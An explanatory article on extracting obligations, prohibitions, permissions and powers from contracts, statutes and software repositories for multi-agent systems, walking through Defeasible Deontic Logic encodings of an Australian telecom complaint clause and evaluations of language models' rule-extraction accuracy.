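# Extracting norms from legal texts and software repositories for artificial agents

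## What is a norm, and where can an artificial agent learn one?

Norm extraction uses language processing to find obligations, prohibitions, permissions and powers in text and restate them in a form that a program can use. The texts are mostly statutes, regulations and contracts, but researchers also use the records of software projects, which contain contributors' written rules and a history of who changed what and who objected. The work draws on law, computational linguistics and, above all, the study of multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous parties interact and none controls the rest. An *agent* here is a program that acts for one of those parties. To issue invoices or share data on someone's behalf, it needs the rules that govern those acts, and writing them all by hand is slow and expensive.

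The word "norm" has many meanings. In *Monitoring norms* (2018), Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith found it used in fields from biology and economics to computer security, and they cite a 1965 typology with 19 kinds of norm. Researchers on multi-agent systems mostly use the word more narrowly, for what *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, calls a standard of correct behaviour. In this sense, a norm is a standard that makes some behaviour required, forbidden, permitted or legally effective for someone under stated conditions.

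### Two parties and a condition

Gao and Singh's *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts* (2014) represents a norm as a directed conditional with four elements, a model taken from Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*. The *subject* is the party on whom the norm falls, and the *object* is the party with respect to whom it applies. The *antecedent* is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the *consequent* is what the norm requires, forbids or allows. In one example clause, the company Generico will send New Alpha an invoice for each purchase order. Generico is the subject, New Alpha is the object, the arrival of an order is the antecedent, and sending an invoice at the applicable price is the consequent.

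The direction of a norm matters because it determines who can complain about a violation. If the rule is only that invoices ought to be sent, it doesn't specify whom Generico has let down when it fails to send one.

Many norms have no condition, so their antecedent is "true". Gao and Singh put 788 of the 838 norms in their sample in this group. That count is probably too high, because their program looked for conditions mainly in clauses that open with words like "if" and "unless", and drafters also state conditions in other ways, such as "without prior consent".

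Multi-agent research commonly uses four types of norm. All four appear in the manufacturing and distribution agreement between Sharp Corporation and Danger Inc. that Gao and Singh use as an example.

| Type | What it does | Example from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject undertakes to the object to bring about the consequent | Sharp will ensure an adequate supply of spare parts for warranty repairs |
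| Prohibition | The object forbids the subject to bring about the consequent | Danger must not issue a press release mentioning Sharp without Sharp's prior consent |
| Authorization | The object allows the subject to bring about the consequent | Danger may use test results internally for product management and planning |
| Power | The object enables the subject to change the norms between them | If the agreement ends for a reason other than Danger's material breach, Danger may buy Sharp's tooling at a reasonable price |

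Gao and Singh themselves count six types of norm. They split commitments into promises to do something and claims that something is true, such as a seller's warranty that she owns the goods, and they treat sanctions as a separate type. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (Haque and Singh, 2024) uses the four types in the table.

Authorization and power are the hardest pair to tell apart because English uses "may" for both. Haque and Singh distinguish them by whether any norm changes. When a manufacturer uses the purchaser's equipment under the agreed conditions, no norm between them changes, so the clause allowing it is an authorization. A purchaser who cancels an order exercises a power, because the cancellation ends a commitment. An agent with rules only for what it must and must not do would treat the cancellation as just another message and keep manufacturing. Singh (2025),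 in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, compares these types with the legal concepts of the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a power as the ability to change another party's claims and duties.

Powers and authorizations are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Haque and Singh classify termination as a power, but they present a ChatGPT output as fully correct even though it labels one company's right to terminate on sixty days' notice an authorization.

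An authorization can also make the party who grants it accountable. In *A Gray Box Conceptual Model for Accountability and Ethics in Business Contracts*, Singh and Gao describe a laboratory that authorizes a collaborator to control an instrument. If the authorization's conditions hold and the collaborator still can't control the instrument, the laboratory is accountable for that failure.

### Regularities, sentences and norms in force

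Someone who wants an agent to "learn the norms" may mean regularities in behaviour, sentences that state rules, or norms in force, and one often exists without the others.

Most people in a public park walk about, though nobody requires it or scolds a person who sits down. Some social scientists would still call this habit a norm. Dastani and colleagues report a distinction between descriptive norms (what people do) and injunctive norms (what they should do), where only injunctive norms can carry sanctions. On the definition above, walking about in parks is not a norm. Conversely, a speed limit binds drivers even on a road where nearly everyone exceeds it.

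In *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished a norm from its *norm-formulation*, the words or signs that express it. He concluded that the form of a sentence can never determine whether it formulates a norm, because that depends on how the sentence is used. For example, the Finnish constitution said that the president assumes office on 1 March after the election, which reads as a description but is a prescription. "If the hut is to be habitable it ought to be heated" contains "ought" but only states a fact about huts. A pedestrian light reading "Cross now" uses an imperative to grant a permission. Gao and Singh's program begins by discarding every sentence without a signal word such as "must", "can" or "agree", so it would presumably discard the Finnish clause.

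A norm in force binds a particular party now. A contract clause does this only if the contract is in effect and the clause's conditions are met, so even a clear clause in an unsigned draft binds nobody. Laws and orders need words to exist because, on von Wright's account, making them known to the people they address is part of creating them. People learn customs largely by imitation, with little need for words, so a custom can be in force without any text for a program to extract it from.

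Philosophers disagree about what sustains such unwritten norms. One tradition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, treats them as equilibria that rest on self-fulfilling expectations, so each person conforms partly because of what they believe about the others. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) propose to ground social norms in processes of communication instead. If they are right, a record of what people say to one another about conduct should be better evidence of a norm than a record of the conduct.

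### From single norms to a specification

Norms usually come with related norms. The press-release ban in the Sharp agreement has an exception if Sharp consents, and Sharp has a further duty not to unreasonably withhold or delay that consent. Either party may also terminate the agreement if the other commits a material breach and fails to cure it within 45 days of written notice. Gao and Singh classify this termination clause as a sanction, which Singh and Gao define as a penalty or reward that depends on the state of another norm. A program that extracted only the ban would capture what Danger must not do but miss who can lift the ban and what may follow a breach.

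A *normative structure* is a set of norms together with their exceptions, priorities, sanctions and the authority to change them. Defeasible Deontic Logic is one formal language for expressing the exceptions and priorities.

A *specification* states required behaviour precisely enough to decide whether a given action complies. The core of the press-release ban is nearly that precise, because a program can search a draft for Sharp's name and a file for Sharp's consent. The terms "unreasonably withheld" and "material breach" are not nearly precise enough. In Gao and Singh's scheme, a tool extracts the norms, and a human designer then edits them into a specification for the multi-agent system. They claim that this saves the designer labour, but not that it replaces the designer.

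Even a good specification does not determine what the agent will do. Singh and colleagues distinguish the norm from the *policy*, which is whatever determines a party's choices and may or may not comply with the norm.

### Three routes to a norm

An agent can come by its norms because a designer supplies them, because it observes other agents, or because it reads documents.

In *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) complained that most research on normative multi-agent systems assumed agents somehow knew the norms beforehand, from a leader or from an institution that prescribed them. The assumption suited researchers who were studying how to represent norms in logic, how to build agents that take them into account, and how to enforce them, since all of these questions start from a norm that is already known. Others studied how norms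 emerge among agents, but many of them used game-theoretic models in which an agent learns the strategy with the highest payoff and has no concept of what others expect of it.

Specifying norms in advance also suited the systems. Singh and colleagues describe the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project for sharing oceanographic instruments and data. A participant joins an organisation by adopting a role, which carries privileges and liabilities. Participants don't have to discover these norms, because they accept them when they join. But writing norms is laborious, and Gao and Singh attribute industry's resistance to multi-agent systems to the perceived cost of eliciting them. An agent that moves between societies will also eventually enter one that its designer never considered.

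Savarimuthu and colleagues developed Candidate Norm Inference, an algorithm that lets an agent infer norms by observing sanctions. In their example, an agent watches others in a park and records what they do. It can already recognise certain acts, such as yelling or a disapproving shake of the head, as sanctions. When one agent sanctions another, the observer retrieves the last few events before the sanction, say three. It drops very common acts such as moving around, assuming they are unlikely to be the offence. Then it counts how often each remaining act, or sequence of acts, occurs before a sanction. In the worked example, eating, littering, and eating followed by littering each preceded all ten sanctions, while littering followed by eating preceded five. With the threshold at 50%, all four patterns become *candidate norms*, meaning possible prohibitions. The observer then asks a nearby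 agent about each candidate in turn. If that agent confirms that the society has such a norm, the candidate becomes an *identified norm*.

That last step matters more than the algorithm's name suggests, because counting cannot separate eating from littering when the same agents do both. In one simulation with 100 agents, four of which punished littering, an observer had seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25%, three at 50% and one at 100%. The one left at 100% was eating, so the strictest threshold had eliminated littering, the correct answer. Asking a neighbour can correct this, provided the neighbour knows the norm and reports it truthfully. Savarimuthu and colleagues concede that they did not test the method against rogue agents that punish at random, and that a penalty may arrive days after the act, as a speeding fine does. They also assume that an agent can recognise a sanction,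 which they admit is a difficult problem.

Documents let an agent learn norms without waiting to see someone reprimanded for breaking them. A typical contract can contain hundreds of normative statements, and Gao and Singh point out that managers and technical staff have presumably already accepted it, or are at least considering it. Their program relied on grammatical features and a classifier trained on labelled sentences. Ten years later, Haque and Singh skipped the training and put definitions of the four norm types into a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. A document cannot prove that its norms are still in force or that anyone acts on them. Software repositories are attractive to norm miners partly because they hold both written guidelines and a history of people's reactions.

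### Scoring an extraction

Researchers measure how well a program extracts norms by comparing its output with a *gold standard*, a set of correct answers made by hand. Gao and Singh built theirs by labelling 868 contract sentences themselves and discussing their disagreements. *Precision* is the share of extracted items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct items that the program extracted.

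Their figures for sanctions are small enough to check by hand. The gold standard contained 12 sanction sentences, and the classifier scored a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.25. Those rates imply that it labelled seven sentences as sanctions and got three of them right:

precision = 3/7 ≈ 0.43  
recall = 3/12 = 0.25

So it raised four false alarms and missed nine real sanctions. A false alarm gives an agent a rule that doesn't exist, while a miss leaves it ignorant of one that does. Neither precision nor recall means much alone, because a program that labelled all 868 sentences as sanctions would have perfect recall but a precision of about 0.01. Researchers therefore often add the F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For sanctions it is 0.32. Twelve sentences are very few to learn from, and on the 223 promises to do something the same classifier had a precision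 of 0.87 and a recall of 0.80.

Recall also depends on what went into the gold standard. Gao and Singh drew theirs from sentences that had already passed the signal-word filter, so a norm that the filter removed could not count as a miss. They checked the filter separately on one randomly chosen contract, where 63 of the 66 sentences that stated norms contained a signal word. One of the other three made the customer "responsible for all disposing cost of unacceptable materials".

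## How does a legal sentence become a rule a machine can apply?

Before a computer can check actions against a legal norm, a person or program has to rewrite the sentence that states it as a formal rule. This coder splits the text, picks out the sentences that state norms, and works out who must do what and when. The coder then names the basic facts, labels each rule as an obligation, prohibition or permission, and writes the rules out. The last step is to connect rules that refer to one another and decide which prevail when they conflict.

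Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code lets a supplier close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used this part of the Code to test whether language models can turn legal text into logic. Dragoni, Villata and colleagues (2016), in *Combining NLP Approaches for Rule Extraction from Legal Documents*, had already tried grammatical parsers on the same part.

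The clause comes from the 2012 edition, so it serves as an exercise, not a guide to current Australian law. The industry body's summary of Communications Alliance's *C628:2019 Telecommunications Consumer Protections (TCP) Code* (2019) doesn't list complaint handling among the code's subjects. The regulator has a separate industry standard on complaints, and ACMA (2025) published draft amendments to it.

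### Splitting the text

Legal drafters often use nested lists, and an item several levels down often has no subject or main verb. The section that Dragoni and colleagues used has five levels of nesting. One item, "email", makes sense only under "within 2 Working Days of receipt where the Complaint is made by", which sits under "Acknowledging a Complaint".

Their program treats the document as a tree and joins the pieces along each path from the root to a final item. The list above has four final items (email, the supplier's website, post and a recorded telephone message), so it becomes four full sentences, each with the same two-day deadline.

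Horner and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek R1, to split the legal text into pieces. They told it to break up lists only if they had more than two elements. When the pieces were too long, the models formalizing them lost information. When the pieces were too short, the models were less likely to name the same fact consistently across pieces.

Where a program splits a legal text also affects how it handles exceptions. In civil-law systems such as Brazil's, each article opens with a *caput*, which states the general rule, and the paragraphs and items below it add conditions and restrictions. *NORKE* (de Souza, Regino and dos Reis, 2026) makes the caput the root of a small graph and attaches everything else to it. A program that separated a paragraph from its caput could extract an exception without the rule it qualifies.

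### Norms, parties and conditions

Dragoni and colleagues used a word list to find the sentences that state norms, as Gao and Singh had done for contracts. They started with a few keywords and used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to find synonyms and broader and narrower terms. They did this three times and checked the additions by hand after each round. In the resulting list, "must" signals an obligation and "not be allowed" signals a prohibition.

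A filter like this can remove sentences that the rules depend on. Australia's Crimes Act hides some old convictions from public view after a "waiting period", which it defines as five years if the courts dealt with the offender as a minor and ten years otherwise. The definition doesn't require anyone to do anything, but no program can apply the scheme without it. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif (in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language*, 2025) encode the definition with *constitutive rules*, which define one concept in terms of others.

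de Souza and colleagues write a norm as M(A, Act | C), where the modality M applies to agent A performing the action Act under condition C. In the complaint clause, the agent is the supplier, the action is closing a complaint, and the condition is consent or compliance with one of three other clauses. This form leaves out the party to whom the supplier owes the duty. Horner and colleagues' rules leave out both parties, because an expression like closeComplaint(X) refers only to the complaint. An agent that applies such a rule has to be told separately that it is acting for the supplier. The rule also doesn't show who may object to a wrongful closure, which Gao and Singh's directed norms record.

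### Naming the atoms

An *atom* is a named basic fact used to build formal rules. Here, complaint(X) means that X is a complaint, consentConsumer(X) means that the consumer consents to closing X, and closeComplaint(X) means that the supplier closes it.

Coders disagree about how finely to divide facts. Horner and colleagues prompt the model to avoid urgentComplaint(X) and write two atoms instead, complaint(X) and urgent(X). In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) advise human coders to do the opposite and keep an adjective with the noun it specialises, so that "divorced spouse" becomes the single atom divorced_spouse. Governatori co-wrote both papers. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but if a rule requires urgentComplaint(X) and the record contains complaint(X) and urgent(X), the program will not find a match.

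A fact named in a rule still needs a definition of when it is true. A complaint might count as closed when staff stop working on it, or only when they tell the consumer they have stopped. Silence might or might not count as consent. ACMA defines "closed" in its standard, but the atom closeComplaint(X) doesn't include that definition, so whoever enters facts about real complaints has to supply one.

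Coders also leave out what seems obvious to them. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may assume the ban doesn't apply to someone in a wheelchair and never write this down, and then the program can't conclude it.

### Assigning the modality

The clause contains "must", which normally signals an obligation, but a supplier has no obligation to close anything under it. An early version of Horner and colleagues' prompt produced exactly this mistake:

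```
complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [O] closeComplaint(X)
```

Under this rule, a supplier would have to close the complaint as soon as the consumer agreed, even if it had good reason to keep working on the complaint. The correct label is permission, and Horner and colleagues report that later versions of the prompt did not produce this error. The word "only" makes the clause a prohibition with exceptions.

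### Defeasible Deontic Logic

Exceptions are awkward in classical logic because it is monotonic, meaning new information can never cancel a conclusion. If "X is a complaint" implies "closing X is forbidden", then closing X remains forbidden even after the consumer's consent is added as a fact. A coder can work around this by writing every exception into the rule as a negative condition, but must then rewrite the rule for each new exception. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) calls such workarounds cumbersome and describes languages with built-in support for exceptions.

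Defeasible Deontic Logic, or DDL, is one of these. A *defeasible* rule holds unless a stronger applicable rule defeats it. As Horner and colleagues present it, a rule has the form

```
r: a1, ..., an ⇒ c
```

where r is the rule's name, a1 to an are its premises, and c is its conclusion. The commas mean "and". For "or", the coder writes separate rules. A minus sign means "not". [O] marks an obligation, [F] a prohibition and [P] a permission, and [F] closeComplaint(X) means the same as [O] -closeComplaint(X). None of these operators expresses a power, so a right to terminate a contract needs some other treatment.

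The *superiority relation* specifies which rule prevails when two rules with opposite conclusions both apply. The notation r1 > r0 means that r1 prevails over r0.

To prove a conclusion, the program first needs an *applicable* rule for it, meaning one whose premises it has already proved. Then it checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. It can discard an opposing rule by showing that one of its premises cannot be proved, or defeat it with a stronger applicable rule for the original conclusion. If it can do neither for even one opposing rule, the proof fails. The stronger rule need not be the one that started the proof, because different applicable rules for the conclusion can defeat different opposing rules.

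Cristani and colleagues add two conditions for obligations, which also cover prohibitions. First, an explicit permission to do the opposite counts as an opposing rule. Second, only an obligation rule can defeat that permission, since a second permission can't reinstate an obligation. In their example, drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. The coder writes a general prohibition on U-turns at traffic lights and a separate permission for places with the sign.

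DDL also has features that the complaint clause doesn't need. *Strict* rules have no exceptions, so coders use them for definitions such as "a sale is a contract". *Defeaters* block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. A coder can also arrange obligations in a sequence, so that violating one brings the next into force. For example, an offender may have to pay a fine, then do community service if they don't pay, then go to prison if they don't do the service.

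### Closing a complaint

The complaint clause needs one general prohibition, four permissions and four priorities:

```
r0: complaint(X)                      ⇒ [F] closeComplaint(X)
r1: complaint(X), consentConsumer(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r2: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r3: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.d(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
r4: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.e(X)  ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

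r1 > r0,  r2 > r0,  r3 > r0,  r4 > r0
```

The five rules follow Horner and colleagues, who write r0 in its equivalent form with [O] and a minus sign. The priorities come from reading consent and compliance as exceptions to the ban. They don't come from the paper's experiments, which left out the superiority relation because the dataset offered few chances to use it.

Suppose a supplier's records contain only one fact, complaint(17). Rule r0 applies and supports the prohibition. The four permissions oppose it, but each has a second premise that the program can't prove, so the program discards all four and concludes that the supplier may not close complaint 17. Nobody has to record that the consumer refused, because the lack of any proof of consent is enough.

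If the consumer then agrees and someone adds consentConsumer(17), rules r0 and r1 both apply. The program can no longer prove the prohibition, because r1 opposes it and no stronger prohibition defeats r1. It can prove that the supplier may close the complaint, because r1 applies and the only opposing rule, r0, is weaker.

The priority r1 > r0 is needed only to prove the permission. Without it, consent would still block the prohibition, but r0 would also block the permission, so the program could prove neither. An agent designed to do anything not forbidden would then close the complaint, while one designed to wait for explicit permission would leave it open.

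Leaving out r0 can look harmless because the resulting four permissions closely follow the clause's wording, but they forbid nothing. Horner and colleagues use this as their example of an incomplete formalization. One of the patterns in Dragoni and colleagues' program has the same gap. Given an obligation followed by "unless" and a condition, it produces a permission not to comply when the condition holds, but no rule stating the obligation itself. Dragoni and colleagues print only some of their patterns, so another pattern may supply the missing rule.

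In another experiment, a language model wrote the prohibition with four negative premises: no consent, and no compliance with (c), (d) or (e). Horner and colleagues count this as an error because complaint(X) alone would have been enough. The longer rule is also dangerous because, under Cristani and colleagues' definition of an applicable rule, the program must prove a negative premise like any other. The record for complaint 17 contained nothing about consent at first, so the program could not have proved that the consumer had refused. The prohibition would not have applied, and the supplier could have closed the complaint without breaking any rule in the program.

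Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Suppose that a consumer can withdraw consent:

```
r5: complaint(X), withdrawnConsent(X) ⇒ [F] closeComplaint(X)
r5 > r1
```

If the consumer in complaint 17 consents and then withdraws, r5 defeats r1 and the prohibition returns. The coder adds a rule and a priority without changing the existing rules. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), frontier language models fail on this kind of chain ("A unless B, unless C") when they evaluate legislation directly. This failure is a reason to translate the law into formal rules even when an agent can read the original text.

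### Does "only" permit anything?

The four permissions depend on how one reads the clause. On a narrow reading, the clause bans closing a complaint without consent or compliance, but leaves open whether the supplier may close it when one of those conditions holds. The rules above use the broad reading, on which the clause also permits closure in that case.

*The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes the work of Layman Allen, who argued from the 1950s for drafting statutes with symbolic logic. Allen found that "unless" in an American patent statute could mean "if not x then y" or "if x then not y". He counted eight possible interpretations of a section of the Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind a sale. Courts tended to adopt only one, because other sections of the Act supported it.

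For complaints, the choice of reading matters when another rule also forbids closure. Suppose suppliers may not close any complaint that the industry ombudsman is investigating, and a consumer consents during an investigation. On the broad reading, r1 permits closure and blocks the ombudsman rule unless the coder also makes that rule superior to r1. On the narrow reading, consent removes only the prohibition in r0, so the ombudsman rule still forbids closure. The coder has to pick a reading to write the rules, but the clause's wording alone may not show which is right.

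### When one clause refers to another

Rules r2, r3 and r4 depend on compliance with other clauses. To apply r2, the program has to prove complied8.2.1.c(17), so someone must enter that fact or another rule must conclude it. Horner and colleagues found that the language models created suitable atoms for these references but didn't use those atoms when formalizing the clauses they refer to.

Suppose, for illustration, that clause (c) requires the supplier to write to the consumer. A model might reasonably produce this:

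```
c1: complaint(X) ⇒ [O] writeToConsumer(X)
```

After the supplier writes the letter, the records contain writeToConsumer(17). Nothing connects that fact to complied8.2.1.c(17), so the program discards r2. If the consumer hasn't consented, r0 still forbids closure, and the agent refuses a closure that the Code allows. A reviewer who read c1 and r2 separately would find nothing wrong with either.

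A constitutive rule repairs the link:

```
c2: complaint(X), writeToConsumer(X) ⇒ complied8.2.1.c(X)
```

The coder must decide what compliance with clause (c) means. Suppose the clause required a letter only for urgent complaints. A supplier that sent no letter about an ordinary complaint has not broken the clause, so in one sense it has complied. If that counted as compliance under r2, the supplier could close every ordinary complaint without asking anyone, and the consent requirement would protect few consumers. Rule c2 excludes this reading by requiring an actual letter. A sensible lawyer would also reject it, but the program would apply it if the coder added a second rule that derived complied8.2.1.c(X) from -urgent(X).

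The same mismatch occurs without cross-references. The expert version of the rules uses one atom, resolvable15Days(X), throughout, but the models produced variants such as resolveIn15Days(X) and resolvedBy15Days(X) for different pieces of text. One model produced 96 atoms where the experts had 69.

Horner and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They gave the models the whole history of earlier formalizations, which slightly lowered the scores.
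- They supplied only a list of the atoms used so far. The models reused more of them, but often where they didn't belong.
- They put all the pieces of text into one request. Reuse rose slightly, but the models merged facts that needed separate rules.

They conclude that better prompts alone won't solve the cross-reference problem and suggest adding a stage to make the rules consistent after the model writes them.

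de Souza and colleagues settle the vocabulary beforehand. A human expert defines all the classes and relations, and the language model may use these but may not add any. This should prevent most accidental synonyms, although it means that the expert has to foresee every concept that the documents will need. For human coders, Cristani and colleagues recommend a shared glossary and thesaurus.

They also recommend testing the finished rules on scenarios. The coder decides a case herself, runs the same case through the program, and investigates any difference. A case in which the supplier complied with clause (c) but had no consent would immediately reveal the broken link between c1 and r2, which the coder would probably miss by reading the rules one by one.

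Some references don't contain a clause number. For example, another part of the Code requires suppliers to take certain actions "to enable this outcome", but the outcome appears elsewhere in the document. Dragoni and colleagues left finding it to future work.

### From hand-coding to language models

At first, people did every step themselves. A landmark 1986 paper by Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, expressed a statute in a form that a computer could reason with. Government agencies have hand-coded laws too, though usually in ordinary software. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, describes how French agencies divide the work. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn that into code, often without looking at the statute again. The programmers are therefore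 unlikely to catch mistakes in the specification.

Hand-coding is also slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages only 4 to 5 pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. At that rate, a 400-page law would take one person 80 to 100 working days. They call the figure anecdotal but say an experiment by Cristani and colleagues confirms it. The rate must vary a good deal between texts, because Cristani and colleagues forecast coding time from the coder's knowledge, the length of the text and the length of its chains of references.

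Parsers and patterns automated the first draft of the rules. In 2011, Wyner and Peters proposed a linguistic method for extracting rules from regulations, but it required people to annotate the text. Dragoni and colleagues wrote a program that didn't need the annotation. It used the Stanford Parser to find the grammatical structure of each sentence, split the sentence where subordinate clauses began, labelled the pieces with the word list, and then applied patterns to produce rules. For example, one sentence requires suppliers to acknowledge a complaint within two working days "where the Complaint is made by email". The word "where" marks the condition, so the program wrote a rule with a complaint made by email as its premise and the acknowledgement as an obligation. A second parser, which looked for logical relations between words, confirmed some of the rules and found two more.

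The method needed no training data, but people still had to write the patterns, adapt the program to each document's structure, and match the document's terms to the ones they wanted in the rules. Horner and colleagues later judged that the method took many iterations, depended on the input's format, and did not much reduce the time needed to produce a complete working encoding. Governatori worked on both projects, so this was partly an assessment of his own earlier research.

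Trained classifiers replaced handwritten patterns with labelled examples. Koptelov et al. (2025) report that a system for identifying rules in French urban documents was over 90% accurate on each type of segment. But such a classifier only sorts pieces of text, and someone still has to write the formal rules. In *Automatic Extraction of Legal Norms*, Ferraro and colleagues tested tools that go further by extracting relations or translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning, and called them promising. Horner and colleagues judged the same work less favourably, saying that the tools needed more training data than anyone had and performed worse than handwritten rules.

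Language models need far fewer examples. Horner and colleagues' best prompt contained three, along with instructions to define the atoms, work out the if-then structure, identify the modalities and write the rules. With this prompt, a model could draft rules directly from a piece of the Code without handwritten grammatical patterns, and it did about as well as the 2016 program. When separate models named the atoms and wrote the rules, most of the errors came from the naming.

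People still had to check the models' drafts, reconcile the atoms, repair the references and add the priorities. The models' output also varied between runs, even with settings meant to prevent this. Some researchers still prefer to write the first draft themselves. *XAI-LAW* (2026) reports encoding articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand, after consulting legal experts, because ChatGPT failed to capture what the law means by an object's physical adherence to a victim's body.

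Horner and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and o3, which are now several generations old. Newer models may well name atoms more consistently, but they would still have to decide what counts as complying with clause (c). A mistake there would be easy to miss because the resulting rule would look well formed.

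## How accurately do language models extract rules from laws and contracts?

Language models usually find the passages that state norms, and the better ones usually label those norms correctly. Models are much less reliable at reproducing a whole rule. In a 2025 test on the Australian telecommunications code, no model matched more than 69% of the experts' rules in full. Most published scores come from models that are now old or small, and researchers measure extraction so differently that scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

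### The complaint-handling test

Horner and colleagues tested eight models on sections 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the Code, which contain 22 snippets of text. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-R1. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The models received the snippets one at a time in some runs and all in one request in others. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 44 snippets from other sections. One pass through these examples improved its results under two of the three settings. Further passes made them worse, a sign that the model was fitting the examples too closely.

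They then compared the output with a gold standard of 69 atoms and 52 rules. A rule could match in its consequent alone (for example, "the supplier may close the complaint") or in both its premises and its consequent.

| What had to match | Highest precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 86.21% (DeepSeek-R1, all snippets at once) | 84.06% (o3, one snippet at a time) |
| Consequents | 93.33% (GPT-4o, fine-tuned) | 84.62% (o3, one snippet at a time) |
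| Full rules | 80.56% (GPT-4o, all snippets at once) | 69.23% (o3, o4-mini and fine-tuned GPT-4o) |

The paper's prose credits the 80.56% to a fine-tuned GPT-4o, but its table gives that figure to the ordinary model.

No configuration had both the highest precision and the highest recall for full rules. The GPT-4o run with the highest precision wrote 36 rules, of which 29 were correct, and missed 23 of the experts' 52. The best balance came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o that wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched the experts' rules and nine did not. It missed 16 of the experts' rules, giving it a precision of 80.00% and a recall of 69.23%.

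Some of the nine may have been correct. Under the scoring method, each generated rule can match at most one gold rule, so a model that splits one expert rule into two accurate ones loses precision. For one snippet, the gold standard has three rules, while the models typically wrote six. The gold standard also has gaps. Clause 8.2.1(b) requires suppliers to explain how they prioritise complaints to any consumer who is unhappy with the timeframes or who asks for urgent treatment. The experts formalized only the case of unhappy consumers, so models that also covered urgent requests lost marks.

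Other features of the test probably raised the scores. An early output for the complaint-closing clause used the same atom as a premise and as the conclusion, so Horner and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt forbidding this. That clause is one of the 22 test snippets, so they developed the prompt partly on the text they used to evaluate it. They also told the model in the prompt that most snippets would need the atom complaint(X), a hint that someone working with an unfamiliar statute could not give.

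### Did the models beat the 2016 parsers?

Dragoni and colleagues' program wrote 41 rules for the same sections, and 24 of them fully matched the gold standard, a precision of 58.54%. This was well below GPT-4o's 80.56%. The program's recall was 66.67%, slightly below the best models' 69.23%.

These figures can't be used to rank the systems. Dragoni and colleagues reported 36 rules in their gold standard, while Horner and colleagues counted 52 in what should be the same set. Against 52 rules, the old program's 24 matches would be a recall of 46%. But the program might also have matched some of the 16 rules missing from the earlier count, so one score can't be converted into the other. Precision has the same problem, because a generated rule counts as correct only if it matches a rule in the gold standard.

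Horner and colleagues say the metrics are not directly comparable, but still conclude that the models performed about as well as the parsers. A fair comparison would require rescoring the 2016 program's output against all 52 rules.

### A score for the complaint clause

The same study has a second scoring method, which doesn't depend on counting matches. A grader answers six yes-or-no questions about the rules a model writes for a snippet:

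1. Do the rules together cover everything in the text?
2. Is each rule syntactically valid and not redundant?
3. Does it have the right meaning?
4. Are the modality and any negations correct?
5. Are the premises appropriate?
6. Are the atom names meaningful, and reused where they should be?

The grader answers questions 2 to 6 for each rule separately. Once a rule fails one of them, it automatically fails the rest. The success score for a snippet is

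```
S = m × (1/n) × Σ (Q2 + Q3 + Q4 + Q5 + Q6) / 5
```

where n is the number of rules, the sum runs over those rules, and each Q is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The multiplier m is 1 if the answer to question 1 is yes and 0.5 if it is no.

For example, the complaint-closing clause has a general prohibition and four permissions. If a model writes the permissions correctly but leaves out the prohibition, each permission passes all five of its questions, so the average is 1. Because the set is incomplete, m is 0.5 and S is 0.5, which is high for a rule set that forbids nothing.

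Other mistakes in the same clause affect the score less but can still be serious. The scores below follow from the formula, assuming the grader accepts each five-rule set as complete.

| What the model writes | S | What happens when an agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct permissions, no prohibition | 0.50 | Nothing forbids closing any complaint |
| All five rules, but with vague atom names | 0.80 | The agent acts correctly, provided the names are consistent |
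| All five rules, but consent creates an obligation to close | 0.88 | The agent must close a complaint as soon as the consumer consents |
| All five rules, but the prohibition requires proof that there was no consent and no compliance | 0.92 | Nothing forbids closing a complaint if the records don't mention consent |

The only harmless rule set in the table scores lower than two that would lead an agent to treat consumers wrongly. The formula weights every rule in a snippet equally and deducts marks according to which question a rule fails, regardless of the consequences. Averaging over snippets further reduces the effect of a harmful error on the score. With 22 snippets, losing the ban on closing complaints lowers the overall score by about 0.02, roughly as much as vague names in two or three snippets would.

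Precision and recall have the same weakness. The four permissions have a precision of 100% and a recall of 80% against a gold standard of five rules. Horner and colleagues also calculate a stricter score that counts only perfect snippets, but a vague name lowers it exactly as much as a missing prohibition does. A later version of the paper refines the success score to measure completeness more precisely. But three of the sets in the table are complete, so completeness is only part of the problem.

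### Obligation, prohibition or permission?

The study's strongest result is for modality. Horner and colleagues report that the models correctly labelled every atom as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, including atoms with no counterpart in the gold standard. The 2016 program correctly labelled 47 of 49.

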